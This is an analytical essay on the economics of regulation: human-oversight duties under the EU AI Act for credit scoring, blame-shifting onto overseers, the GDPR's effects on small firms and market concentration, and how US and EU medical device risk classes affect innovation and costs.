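The ruling also gives credit bureaus a reason to shift the review work back to lenders. If loan officers give real weight to other evidence, the lender no longer draws strongly on the score, and Article 22 doesn't apply to the bureau. A bureau could require this in its contracts with lenders. Each lender would then have to pay for 1,000 examinations a day so that the bureau could avoid doing six.

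### Blame for the overseer

A firm can pass on blame as well as expense. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had little control over. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

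One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over at the most difficult moment.

Responsibility is sometimes harder to divide. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and criticised Uber for doing too little to supervise its drivers or keep them alert. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not Uber. The case only partly fits Elish's description, because the driver could probably have prevented the death.

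A loan officer could be in a similar position. In the invented example of 20-second reviews, officers approve 950 errors a year. If a journalist or regulator later finds the errors, the lender can blame the officers who approved them.

Contracts can make it easier to pass the cost on. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy made the customer's business responsible for the accuracy of what it gave to consumers. Under the current policy, the qualified person "remains responsible". This wording probably doesn't make an employee liable to Anthropic, because Anthropic's contract is with the employer, but the employer could cite it in a disciplinary hearing.

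Employers usually have to compensate people whom their staff harm through carelessness at work, so few loan officers would pay damages themselves. They are more likely to lose a bonus, a job or, in regulated professions, a licence. In theory, employers have to pay more to fill jobs with such risks, but someone applying for a review job can't easily tell how many errors the system makes, and so may not ask for higher pay.

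Article 26 of the AI Act offers some protection by requiring deployers to give overseers authority and support. An officer with 20 seconds per file could argue that the bank failed to meet this requirement. But the requirement doesn't help an officer who never complains, and the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to challenge company guidelines.

### Penalties as proof of oversight

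In Bauer's formal model, a company could show that its oversight is real by promising to pay when it fails. A seller offers credit assessments that an AI system produces and a human expert checks, but the client can't tell whether the expert is capable. In an invented example, each assessment is worth €100,000 to the client and the AI gets 5% of them wrong. A capable expert corrects four-fifths of those errors, so 1% of assessments still fail. The client can prove a failure 48% of the time.

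To compensate the client fully on average, the seller must promise €100,000 / 0.48, or about €208,000, for each proven failure. A seller with a capable expert then expects to pay out €1,000 per assessment. A seller whose expert merely signs whatever the AI produces expects to pay out €5,000, and would lose money at the honest seller's price. The client can therefore infer from the size of the promise which kind of seller it is dealing with.

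In Bauer's notation, this works only if

θ₀ × (1 − ξκ) ≥ 1 / min(ℓ, m)

Here θ₀ is the baseline chance of proving a failure. ξ measures how far the AI and the system that checks it rely on the same underlying model, and κ is the share of errors they have in common. If both make the same mistake, nobody notices it. ℓ is the most the seller can pay and m is the largest penalty courts will enforce, both as multiples of the value of the work. With θ₀ at 0.6 and ξκ at 0.2, the left side is 0.48, so ℓ and m must both be at least 2.08.

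The condition on ℓ is harder for small firms to meet. A start-up with €150,000 can't credibly promise to pay €208,000, even if its experts are excellent. It needs an insurer, and the premium is another cost. A large company can back the promise with its own funds.

Whether the condition on m is met depends on the courts. English courts enforce a penalty larger than the actual loss only if it isn't out of proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer treats preserving capable human oversight as a possible interest of this kind. But the interest exists only if clients pay for such oversight, and they will pay only if courts enforce the penalties that prove it is real. The market can therefore settle into either of two states. Courts may enforce large penalties, which lets clients recognise good oversight, or they may award only compensation, in which case nobody can prove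 that their oversight is good and courts see no interest to protect.

Bauer calculates that the tipping point for England is a multiple of 1.77. If insurers withdraw cover and sellers' funds stay below that level for long enough, the market moves into the second state and remains there even after cover returns. On Bauer's figures, the United States and Austria can reach only the state in which courts award compensation.

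These results depend on the strong assumptions that sellers always write the largest penalty the law might allow, and that courts either enforce it in full or award only compensation. Bauer calibrated the figures from legal sources instead of estimating them from market data, and knows of no court that has accepted human oversight as a legitimate interest. A computer has checked the proofs of the central logic, but this doesn't show that courts or clients behave as the model assumes. Bauer's consultancy could benefit from demand for certified oversight.

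Even if the model is right, the expert pays the penalty to the client, not to the people the decisions affect. An expert who must pay for bad loans but not for wrongful refusals, which rarely come to light, has a good reason to refuse more applicants.

### Services that arrive late or disappear

Firms can also respond to a costly rule by offering less. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, two months later than in most other countries, because of questions from the Irish data-protection authority. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the EU until 2025, citing competition rules. Neither delay involved human oversight. The closest example under the AI Act is the manufacturer that gave up its safety camera, but Bonefeld-Dahl did not list human oversight among the requirements in that case.

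Public bodies usually can't pass the cost on through prices, so taxpayers cover it or applicants wait. A benefits office that receives 80 cases a day but can review only 60 adds 100 to its backlog every five-day week. If the office grants clear cases automatically and reviews only possible refusals, as Anthropic's policy allows where the law permits it, the backlog may disappear. People whose claims are in doubt would still have to wait, and they may be the least able to cope with a delay.

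Small loans are probably more at risk than large ones. A €300 loan for three months at a yearly rate of 10% earns €7.50 in interest. If the lender reviews every application at €5 and accepts 70% of them, each loan it makes has to cover €7.14 of review. That leaves 36 cents for defaults and all other costs, so the lender will either raise the rate steeply or stop offering such loans. If it reviews only the six refusals a day that applicants contest, review costs about four cents per loan and the lender has little reason to stop offering them.

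## What the GDPR did to small firms and competition

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so economists have had time to measure its effects on firms. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it affects more than 20 million firms. Like the AI Act, it creates fixed costs, such as employing a data protection officer, and costs that grow with the business, such as answering customers' requests for their data. Most of the research covers online advertising, apps and start-up investment, and none of the main studies isolates the effect of the right to human intervention in Article 22. The research is therefore better evidence of how a law can favour large firms than of what human oversight will cost.

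### Websites kept Google and dropped its rivals

A newspaper's website may use a dozen outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors and play videos, and many of them receive data about its readers. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked these vendors on more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018, using software that made each visit appear to come from France. Just before the GDPR took effect, the average site used 14.5 vendors. One week later it used 12.4, a drop of 15%, and three-quarters of the drop came within about two days of the deadline.

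Sites mostly dropped the smaller vendors. Among sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's. In similar choices between social media vendors, 87.2% kept Facebook.

The researchers measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all vendors' market shares in per cent. It is close to 0 in a market with many tiny vendors and 10,000 in a monopoly. The researchers couldn't see prices or revenue, so they defined a vendor's market share as its share of all links between websites and vendors.

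| Type of vendor | Index before the GDPR | Index one week later | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| Privacy compliance | 3,925 | 4,116 | +4.9% | +56.5% |

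By the end of 2018, market concentration had returned to its old level overall, but not in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

The overall index is low partly because it counts each Google product as a separate vendor. Google's products together accounted for 28.8% of all links before the GDPR and 31.9% a week later. Counted as one firm, Google would have contributed about 830 points before and 1,020 after. When Johnson and colleagues excluded Google and Facebook, the index fell by 6% over the same period, so the rise in concentration came entirely from those two companies.

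Google and Facebook both lost customers, but their rivals lost more. The share of websites using Google Analytics fell from 78.3% to 72.0%, and Facebook's share fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. The theory of raising rivals' costs describes a stronger result, in which the dominant firm ends up better off. Press reports from the time suggest that both companies' revenue grew faster than Europe's digital advertising market in 2018, but they don't show that the GDPR was the reason.

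The return to the old level of concentration is also hard to interpret. Websites' use of vendors had grown by about 6% in the year before the GDPR. At that rate, the average site would have had about 15 vendors by the end of 2018, slightly more than it actually had. Johnson and colleagues had only one measurement from before the deadline and no group of unaffected websites, so they trusted their results for the first week much more than those for December. Regulators also issued no fines over these practices until December 2020, when the French data-protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Some websites may have returned to their old practices when they weren't penalized.

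Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, tracked over 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, which gave them a longer record from before the law. In their data, too, every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Less popular websites changed the most, which Peukert and colleagues took as a sign that the GDPR had affected smaller organisations disproportionately. Johnson and colleagues found deeper cuts on more popular sites, but the two results may be compatible, because their sample covered only leading websites and so included few truly small ones.

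Small websites also seem to have lost visitors. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) covers 6,387 websites in 24 industries and finds that weekly visits were 4.9% lower three months after the law took effect and 10% lower after 18 months. The losses were concentrated among the smallest sites, although nearly a quarter of all sites gained visits. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) reports that concentration among websites rose most in the first three to nine months and was still higher after 18 months. The effect on websites apparently outlasted the effect on vendors, which may have faded by December 2018.

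### A million apps disappear

Google Play, the app store for Android phones, had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a million of them within a year. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) attribute this loss to the GDPR. They followed 4.1 million apps from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps a quarter had been leaving the store, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. The number of new apps fell by 47%.

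Their model separates the decision to launch an app from the decision to keep one going:

- launch a new app if r − Δ > C₁
- keep an existing app if ρ − Δ > K

Here r is the revenue the developer expects and ρ is the revenue an existing app earns. Δ is the revenue lost because of the GDPR, for example from less precisely targeted advertising. C₁ is the cost of developing an app that complies, and K is the cost of making an existing app comply. The law can therefore stop developers from making a new app that would have been worth developing at the old cost, and it can lead them to withdraw an existing app that earns too little to justify the cost of compliance.

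Janßen and colleagues found that some of the missing new apps would have been valuable. The number that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The researchers estimate that the lower rate of new launches would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to support a recent version of Android, and it then deleted those whose developers had not updated them. This was the first clean-up on this scale in the store's ten-year history. Over 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number of apps in its store hardly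 changed between the first and second quarters of 2018.

Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies but thought the relevant changes came too early or too late to explain the spike. They seem to have missed the clean-up. They also compared developers in the EU, who lost 42.1% of their apps in the following year, with developers in six distant countries, who lost 37.7% to 50%, depending on the country. They took this as evidence of the law's worldwide reach, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would produce the same pattern.

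Their evidence on new apps is stronger because launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. The decline started before May 2018, which fits developers preparing for the law but could also mean that the app market was maturing.

In October 2019, Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Developers who had gone out of business couldn't answer, so the true shares could be higher. But the survey counts a developer who removed one of twenty apps the same as one who removed their only app, so it supports the claim that the GDPR ended some apps, but not that it ended a third of them.

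### Investors became more careful

A start-up usually needs outside money before it earns much, so a law that makes investors hesitate can hurt it. *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), from INFORMS, the publisher of *Marketing Science*, summarizes a study in which Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The fall was about 31% for data-related ventures and 30.3% for ventures no more than three years old. The effects were larger in the first six months, but some continued in the next six.

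These declines are relative, so they could appear even if European investment stayed flat while American investment grew for unrelated reasons. The comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, which makes a purely American boom a less likely explanation.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates investors by location. EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to deals in US ventures. Deals by EU investors fell by 13%, but not significantly in statistical terms. American investors also became more likely to join deals with EU investors, usually leaving the lead to the European partner.

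This pattern suggests that uncertainty mattered as well as cost. An expensive duty makes a start-up less valuable to any investor, but uncertainty about what the duty requires is a bigger problem for an investor in California than for one in Berlin, who knows more about European law and regulators. The Californian investor can reduce that uncertainty by finding a local partner.

### Small effects on costs and profits

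Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar US firms, leaving out multinationals. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than if they had followed the US trend.

The researchers then estimated how large an increase in the cost of data would have made firms cut back this much. The increase was 22% on average, 28% for software firms and 15% for manufacturers. It was smaller for firms with more employees, so in this respect the law did favour large firms.

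Data is only a small part of most firms' spending, however, so total production costs rose by about 0.6% for software firms, 0.2% for services and 0.1% for manufacturers. A software firm with yearly costs of €1 million would pay about €6,200 more. The estimate covers only variable costs, which rise with the amount of data. It leaves out fixed costs, such as a lawyer's fee for writing a firm's first privacy policy, and these may be a small firm's biggest problem.

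Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, measured the GDPR's effect on profits, which fixed costs affect. Their data covers about 277,000 firms with patents from 2011 to 2020. They compared industries that sell a lot to EU consumers with industries that sell little, and excluded EU firms from the main analysis because other events in the EU could distort the results. Profits fell by 2.1% at the technology firms most exposed to EU consumers, while sales did not change. One-off expenses rose by more than a fifth and wage bills by about a tenth. The effect on profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019.

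Firms that bought technology from EU companies also earned less, and Frey and Presidente infer that their suppliers passed on some of the cost. This is one of the few signs of pass-through in the GDPR research, though the study did not observe the suppliers' prices.

The results by firm size depend on the measure used. They did not differ between firms with high and low sales. When size is measured by employees, small firms' profits fell by about two percentage points more than large firms' did. When it is measured by assets, only small firms had a significant loss. The database contains too few small and unproductive firms, and Frey and Presidente advise caution.

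Earlier versions of this research gave much higher figures, which still circulate. In *The GDPR effect*, Frey and Presidente reported that companies selling to the EU lost 8% of their profits across all the industries they studied. In the published article, the effect across all industries is not statistically significant. Tech Monitor reported from the earlier research that profits fell by 4.6% at large IT firms and about 12% at small ones, a clearer difference than any in the published article.

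### Why surveys of compliance spending are weak evidence

Many claims about what the GDPR costs come from surveys in which companies estimate their own spending. Demirer and colleagues list survey averages of $3 million, $5.5 million and $13.2 million per company, with $70 million for the largest firms and $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses. Renda and colleagues used for comparison a consultancy estimate of €33,000–49,500 for a company with 100 employees. Differences in company size and in the dates of the estimates can hardly explain such a gap.

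An average is a poor guide to what a typical firm spends when a few firms spend far more than the rest. If nine companies spend €100,000 each and a tenth spends €20 million, the average is €2.09 million, more than 20 times what most of them pay. Companies with a compliance department are also more likely to answer a survey on compliance. Respondents may count a new security system as GDPR spending even if they would have bought it anyway, and most can't check their estimate against their accounts, which have no line for the GDPR.

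Some of these figures come from consultancies, such as Accenture and PwC, that sell compliance advice and so benefit from high estimates. Demirer and colleagues also make assumptions, but their method relies on what firms did when the law changed rather than what firms say they spent.

Large technology companies also have reasons to emphasise the burden on small ones. Amazon, which a data-protection authority has fined €746 million, promotes a paper by Professor Decarolis that finds the GDPR's costs especially heavy for smaller businesses and start-ups, and calls for "targeted reform of the GDPR". The paper may well be right about small firms, but Amazon's support for reform suggests that the GDPR does not simply benefit large companies.

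### How the law could favour large firms

Fixed compliance costs are the most familiar explanation. Apart from a limited exemption from record-keeping, a small firm has to do much of the same preparation as a large one, with fewer sales to pay for it. The German developers' answers fit this explanation, since 85% complained of administrative burdens and 36% said they didn't know enough about the law's details. The one-off expenses in Frey and Presidente's data also fit. But a vendor's fixed costs can't easily explain why websites dropped small vendors within two days, before those vendors had time to raise their prices or go out of business.

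Consent could favour well-known brands, because readers asked to share data with Google and an unfamiliar company may trust only Google. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing websites that used a consent tool with those that didn't. The concentration index rose by about 25 points in both groups. Another research team examined 1,000 popular EU websites in August 2018 and found none that listed its vendors in the first consent message. Readers therefore rarely saw the names, and websites made the choice to use Google in this market.

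The websites had a reason to use fewer vendors. Peukert and colleagues explain that under the GDPR, a website can be jointly responsible for what a vendor does with readers' data, and that readers can sue the website for damages. Each vendor therefore adds legal work and risk, however little money it brings in. Suppose checking a vendor costs a website €500 a year, and Google earns the website €20,000 while a small advertising company earns it €400. The website would drop the small company even if it believed both companies obeyed the law.

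Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may also have expected large vendors to comply better. This probably doesn't fully explain why websites kept them. In 2018, Google and Facebook had not joined the advertising industry's shared system for passing on readers' consent choices, so websites had to send each of them a separate signal. Most kept them despite the extra work, presumably because their services were worth more.

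Legal uncertainty made these problems worse. Firms did not know how authorities would calculate fines, which could reach 4% of worldwide revenue, or which foreign websites the law covered. Websites with a small share of EU users cut about twice as many vendors as those with mostly EU users. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the first group earned little in the EU but risked a fine based on its worldwide revenue. Many start-ups also depended on large platforms' rules for handling data, and some platforms announced those rules only around the deadline.

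Small firms can also benefit if regulators ignore them. In *Before and after GDPR* (2021), Kollnig and colleagues found no large change in which companies tracked users of Android apps in the UK. Some small tracking companies had won fairly high market shares, and the researchers suggest that they benefited because they drew less attention from the public and regulators. But regulators do fine small firms. Of the 1,730 published GDPR fines in Demirer and colleagues' data, a quarter were for less than €2,000, and most of those were against small businesses.

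### Benefits, short periods and other events in 2018

The CNIL has objected that research on the GDPR concentrates on costs and neglects benefits, such as preventing cybercrime losses through better data security. Most of these studies do leave out the benefits, and several say so. They also count as costs some effects that the law was meant to have. Peukert and colleagues found a lasting fall in the use of third-party cookies, the small files that let outside companies recognise a visitor across websites. The law hurt vendors that lost customers because they collected data the customers didn't need, but website visitors are presumably better off.

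Privacy and competition may conflict under the GDPR, since a law can improve privacy and still leave small firms with less of the market. Websites shared data with fewer companies but sent a larger share of it to the biggest ones, and concentration rose by 19.3% among vendors that probably used personal data.

The studies also covered short periods after the law took effect: six months for Peukert and colleagues, seven for Johnson and colleagues, and less than a year for the first investment study. Such short periods can make temporary effects look permanent, and they miss effects that take longer to appear. For example, websites' loss of visitors doubled between the third month and the eighteenth, and it grew as enforcement increased.

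Firms that the GDPR did not affect are also hard to find. Many websites outside the EU changed their practices even for visitors the law didn't protect, so comparing European and foreign firms may underestimate the effect. An estimate can also be too high if it includes the effects of other events in the same months, such as Google's clean-up of its app store.

Two reviews are broadly negative. Johnson (2024) concludes that the GDPR reduced profits, sped up the exit of products and firms, and slowed the arrival of new ones. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes small and medium-sized firms as increasingly disadvantaged, though it adds that closer scrutiny might push them to develop products that protect privacy better. Both reviews rely largely on the studies above, so they add little independent evidence.

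The GDPR seems to have reduced investment in young European technology firms for at least a year and helped Google gain market share in advertising for at least half a year. It probably raised costs more for small firms than for large ones, though not by much for the average firm. The claim that it eliminated a third of all apps is doubtful.

### Which of these effects human oversight could share

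The largest changes in concentration came from limits on sharing personal data, which a duty of human oversight doesn't impose. A bank that assigns a loan officer to watch a scoring system doesn't have to stop sending data to the vendor. Concentration rose by 5.6% among web vendors that probably did not use personal data, compared with 19.3% among those that did. The lower figure may be closer to the effect of general legal caution, though even these vendors were operating under a data-protection law. Human oversight also has no counterpart to consent under the GDPR, because loan applicants don't choose the bank's software.

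A preference for large vendors could carry over to AI oversight. Suppose a lender is choosing between a famous company's scoring system and a slightly better one from a ten-person firm. Because the lender must follow the vendor's oversight instructions, it may have to find a replacement quickly if the small firm's instructions are poor or the firm closes. A manager will find it easier to defend choosing the famous product. This may affect small lenders most, since a large bank can pay someone to examine an unknown vendor's documents.

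The shift would be slower than it was on the web. A website with 14 vendors can drop two in an afternoon, but a lender usually needs one scoring system and can't just switch it off. Small vendors would lose new contracts over several years rather than existing ones in a week. The conformity assessment, which web vendors did not need in 2018, could reassure a lender somewhat, although credit-scoring vendors carry it out themselves.

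Legal uncertainty is the mechanism the two laws most clearly share. The standard for human oversight is not ready, and the Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk are still a draft. In the first investment study, deals in consumer-facing ventures fell soon after lawmakers adopted the GDPR in 2016, while deals in ventures that sell to businesses fell only once the law was enforceable. Most vendors of credit-scoring or hiring systems sell to businesses, so if investors behave the same way again, funding for these vendors would fall around December 2027. Clear standards before then might prevent this, but extra time alone may not help much, because websites had two years to prepare for the GDPR and most of those that dropped vendors did so at the last moment.

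The AI Act's fixed costs are similar in kind to the GDPR's but larger. Renda and colleagues' first-year estimate for a new quality management system was about eight times the GDPR estimate they compared it with. The GDPR's small average effects are therefore little reassurance for a start-up that must build such a system, although far fewer firms will have to. The GDPR also applied to existing apps as well as new ones, whereas most high-risk systems already on the market are exempt from the AI Act's duties until their design changes significantly. The model of Janßen and colleagues therefore suggests that the AI Act will cause fewer sudden exits than the GDPR did, and that more of any damage will come from discouraging new products.

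A market for compliance tools could reduce these costs. Websites' use of privacy compliance vendors more than doubled by the end of 2018, from a very low level. A small lender might buy a ready-made tool that selects cases for review and records what officers decide. But concentration among the established privacy vendors rose by more than half in the same period, so a few companies could also come to supply most oversight tools. The concentration figure excludes newcomers, which may have made the privacy vendor market more competitive than the figure suggests.

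No cost in these studies is closely comparable to reviewers' time. The GDPR's effect on profits faded within about a year, probably because most of the expense was for one-off changes to computer systems, whereas a loan officer must be paid every month. Demirer and colleagues did measure a recurring cost, and found that firms were still storing less data after two years, but they don't discuss staff who review decisions. Their list of the GDPR's costly duties includes requests from individuals under Articles 14 to 21 but not Article 22, which covers automated decisions.

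Even a perfect study of Article 22 might not have found much effect on firms. A bank that reconsiders six contested refusals a day at €5 each spends about €7,500 a year, too little to show up in its profits. Reviewing all 300 of its daily automatic refusals would cost €375,000 a year, and the GDPR research doesn't show how lenders of different sizes would respond to that.

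## What medical device rules did to small firms and innovation

Medical device regulation has a longer record than the GDPR and provides more evidence about rules that vary with risk. The United States has sorted devices into risk classes since 1976. The EU also had risk classes long before its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made the requirements much stricter. American regulators have moved some types of device into a lower class over the years, so economists can compare similar products under stricter and looser rules.

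### What each class must prove

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigns every generic type of device, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, to one of three classes. The EU has four, and according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a device's class depends on its intended purpose and inherent risks.

| Risk | United States | European Union |
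|---|---|---|
| Low | Class I: the manufacturer generally only registers its facility | Class I: the manufacturer usually declares for itself that the device complies |
| Medium | Class II: the manufacturer usually shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market | Classes IIa and IIb: a notified body checks the quality management system and the technical documentation |
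| High | Class III: the manufacturer generally needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence | Class III: the notified body also expects the strongest clinical evidence, and for some devices an expert panel gives an opinion |

Software marketed for diagnosis or treatment usually falls into Class IIa or IIb in the EU, so a notified body must assess it. If the software uses AI, this assessment requirement also makes it subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties, which don't apply to a simple Class I app.

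The best-known cost figures for the American routes come from a 2010 industry survey led by Josh Makower, a medical technology entrepreneur and investor. Rogers (2025) reports in *Regulating the Innovators* that the survey's average was $24 million for the Class II route and $75 million for premarket approval. The 204 firms that answered were mostly at an early stage and estimated their own FDA-related spending. Firms with a grievance had more reason to answer, and respondents may have included tests they would have run anyway, so the threefold gap between the classes is more believable than either amount.

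### Small firms rarely go first

The first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to the American market waits longer for approval than the companies that follow it. Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) puts the difference at 7.2 months, or 34%, which implies a wait of about 28 months for the first company and 21 months for later ones. Stern estimates that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market.

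The delay also takes up 16–21% of the period in which the pioneer has no competitors, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, which summarises Stern's work. That period would therefore last only about three to four years in total.

Firms that were short of money made up a 25–52% smaller share of pioneers than of later entrants. If they were 40 of every 100 later entrants, for example, they would be 19 to 30 of every 100 pioneers. The approval process may not be the only reason, since developing an unproven device is expensive and risky even without a regulator.

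Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. They fell after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that much of the delay came from uncertainty about what to submit. Small firms in Europe have a similar problem. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* describes a lack of regulatory knowledge as an obstacle for start-ups that make medical software. Vendors of high-risk AI could face the same uncertainty if the standard for human oversight arrives late. The pioneers' delays are less relevant to vendors that assess their own systems, since these vendors don't have to wait for a regulator's decision.

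Stern's data cover approvals from 1977 to 2007, according to Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026) in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*. The FDA has since changed its procedures, so the estimated delay may be out of date.

### What happened when the FDA lowered a device's class

Rogers studied 12 types of device that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, and 56 types that it moved from Class II to Class I, such as ventilator tubing. Rogers compared changes in each type's patents, new products, prices and injuries with changes over the same years in similar types that stayed in their class. The three comparison groups were types with a similar earlier record, types with related medical uses, and types that the FDA moved later. Before the moves, the reclassified types had followed much the same trends as the comparison groups.

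| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per year | Up 140–337%, depending on the comparison group | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| New firms per year | Up 600%, counting firms' first device submissions | Up 72%, counting firms that filed patents |
| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
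| Serious injuries | No consistent change | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

The changes favoured small and inexperienced firms. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, the firms with the least experience of FDA procedures submitted about 850% more new devices, while the most experienced submitted about 50% more. The smallest firms also increased their patenting the most.

Some of these percentages are large because the starting numbers were small. A type of device in Class III attracted a completely new firm about once every ten years, so a 600% increase means seven firms in ten years. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* gives absolute numbers from an earlier version of the research. Moving a type from Class III to Class II led to about 2.3 more new devices a year, and roughly 30% of them came from new entrants. Established companies therefore introduced most of the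 additional products, even though small firms' output grew faster.

The fall in prices is less certain than the growth in new firms. Rogers had no data on what hospitals paid for devices and instead used insurers' payments for whole procedures, which include the doctor's work. Only 15 of the 56 device types could be matched to a procedure, and a language model did the matching. When Rogers used matches made by professional medical coders, the fall was less than half as large.

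### Why fewer rules could mean fewer injuries

The fall in injuries after moves to Class I is surprising, and Rogers attributes it to lawsuits. In the 1990s, a manufacturer that had followed the Class II procedure could often cite this in its defence when an injured patient sued. A Class I manufacturer had no such defence, so it had more to lose from an unsafe product. Injuries fell most for devices made by large firms, which can't easily escape damages by going bankrupt. In 2015, the FDA loosened the rules for another group of devices whose makers had already lost this legal protection, and injuries did not fall.

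The FDA chose types of device with a good safety record, and other types might have done worse, so the results do not show that looser rules are safe in general. Rogers's preferred comparison suggests that moves from Class III to Class II may even have increased hospitalisations, but with only 12 types, it is hard to tell a real increase from chance.

The age of a type of device also seems to matter. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II stops making injuries more serious once it has been on the market for about 30 years. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. By then, manufacturers and regulators know how the device tends to fail. These thresholds come from straight lines fitted to scattered results, and the one for Class II is especially imprecise, but they suggest that regulators should be slower to loosen the rules for new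 technologies.

Legal liability and long experience are weaker safeguards for many AI systems than for medical devices. An injured patient usually knows about the injury and may find a lawyer, but a borrower who is wrongly refused a loan rarely learns of the mistake, so the vendor is less likely to be sued. Lenders have used statistical credit scores since the 1950s, but a new type of model can fail in ways they have not seen before.

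### What certification costs in the EU

The EU tightened its medical device rules after a scandal over a French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse, which had filled breast implants with industrial silicone and harmed thousands of women. The new regulation, which has applied since May 2021, demands stronger clinical evidence and more monitoring after sale. It also applies to products already on the market, and manufacturers have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to recertify most of their older devices.

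The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) has the most detailed cost figures, which come from two surveys. Manufacturers reported everything they spent on a certificate, including staff time, documentation and clinical data, while notified bodies reported only their fees. A manufacturer may need one certificate for its quality management system and others for its products.

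| Average per certificate | Quality management system | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's cost, first certificate | €642,000 | €617,000 |
| Manufacturer's cost, latest certificate | €883,000 | €386,000 |
| Manufacturer's yearly cost afterwards | €73,200 | €48,500 |
| Notified body's fee, latest certificate | €49,000 | €68,300 |
| Notified body's yearly fee afterwards | €23,500 | €16,600 |

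In the survey, manufacturers' costs for the quality management system are far above the €193,000–330,050 that Renda and colleagues used in the AI Act estimate, although the yearly cost is close to their €71,400. The estimate was for one company with 100 employees, whereas the survey includes large manufacturers and seems to count the cost of clinical data.

Notified bodies' fees make up about 6% of what manufacturers reported spending on the latest quality management certificate and 18% of what they reported spending on the latest product certificate. These shares are rough because the two surveys covered different respondents. Still, most of the expense seems to come from manufacturers' internal costs, which a discount on fees would not reduce.

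The averages also rest on few answers, so a single one can change them a lot. Only 25 manufacturers reported the cost of a first quality management certificate, and only 14 reported that of a first product certificate. Under the separate rules for diagnostic tests, five manufacturers reported an average of €1.2 million for a first quality management certificate, but the average was about €132,000 without one certificate that cost €5.5 million and covered many devices.

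Some costs rise with a device's risk. Manufacturers spent an average of about €27,700 evaluating the clinical evidence for reusable surgical instruments in Class I, but as much as €250,000 for a Class III device. These figures exclude new clinical trials, which tend to cost more.

### Are small manufacturers worse off?

Small and medium-sized companies (SMEs) make up around 90% of the European medical technology industry, and most have fewer than 50 employees. Large manufacturers paid 165% more than SMEs for their latest quality management certificate, but a small firm can still pay more per employee. For example, if a company with 25 employees paid €300,000 and one with 2,500 employees paid 165% more, or €795,000, the cost per employee would be €12,000 at the small company and €318 at the large one.

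The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) concludes that the costs of the medical device rules are disproportionate and fall especially on SMEs and makers of niche devices. But the full evaluation says its data did not allow it to compare the cost burden on small and large manufacturers. The conclusion relies largely on what people told the Commission. In its call for evidence, 132 of 393 contributions on the subject described SMEs and niche producers as disproportionately affected, and just over half of these came from companies and business associations.

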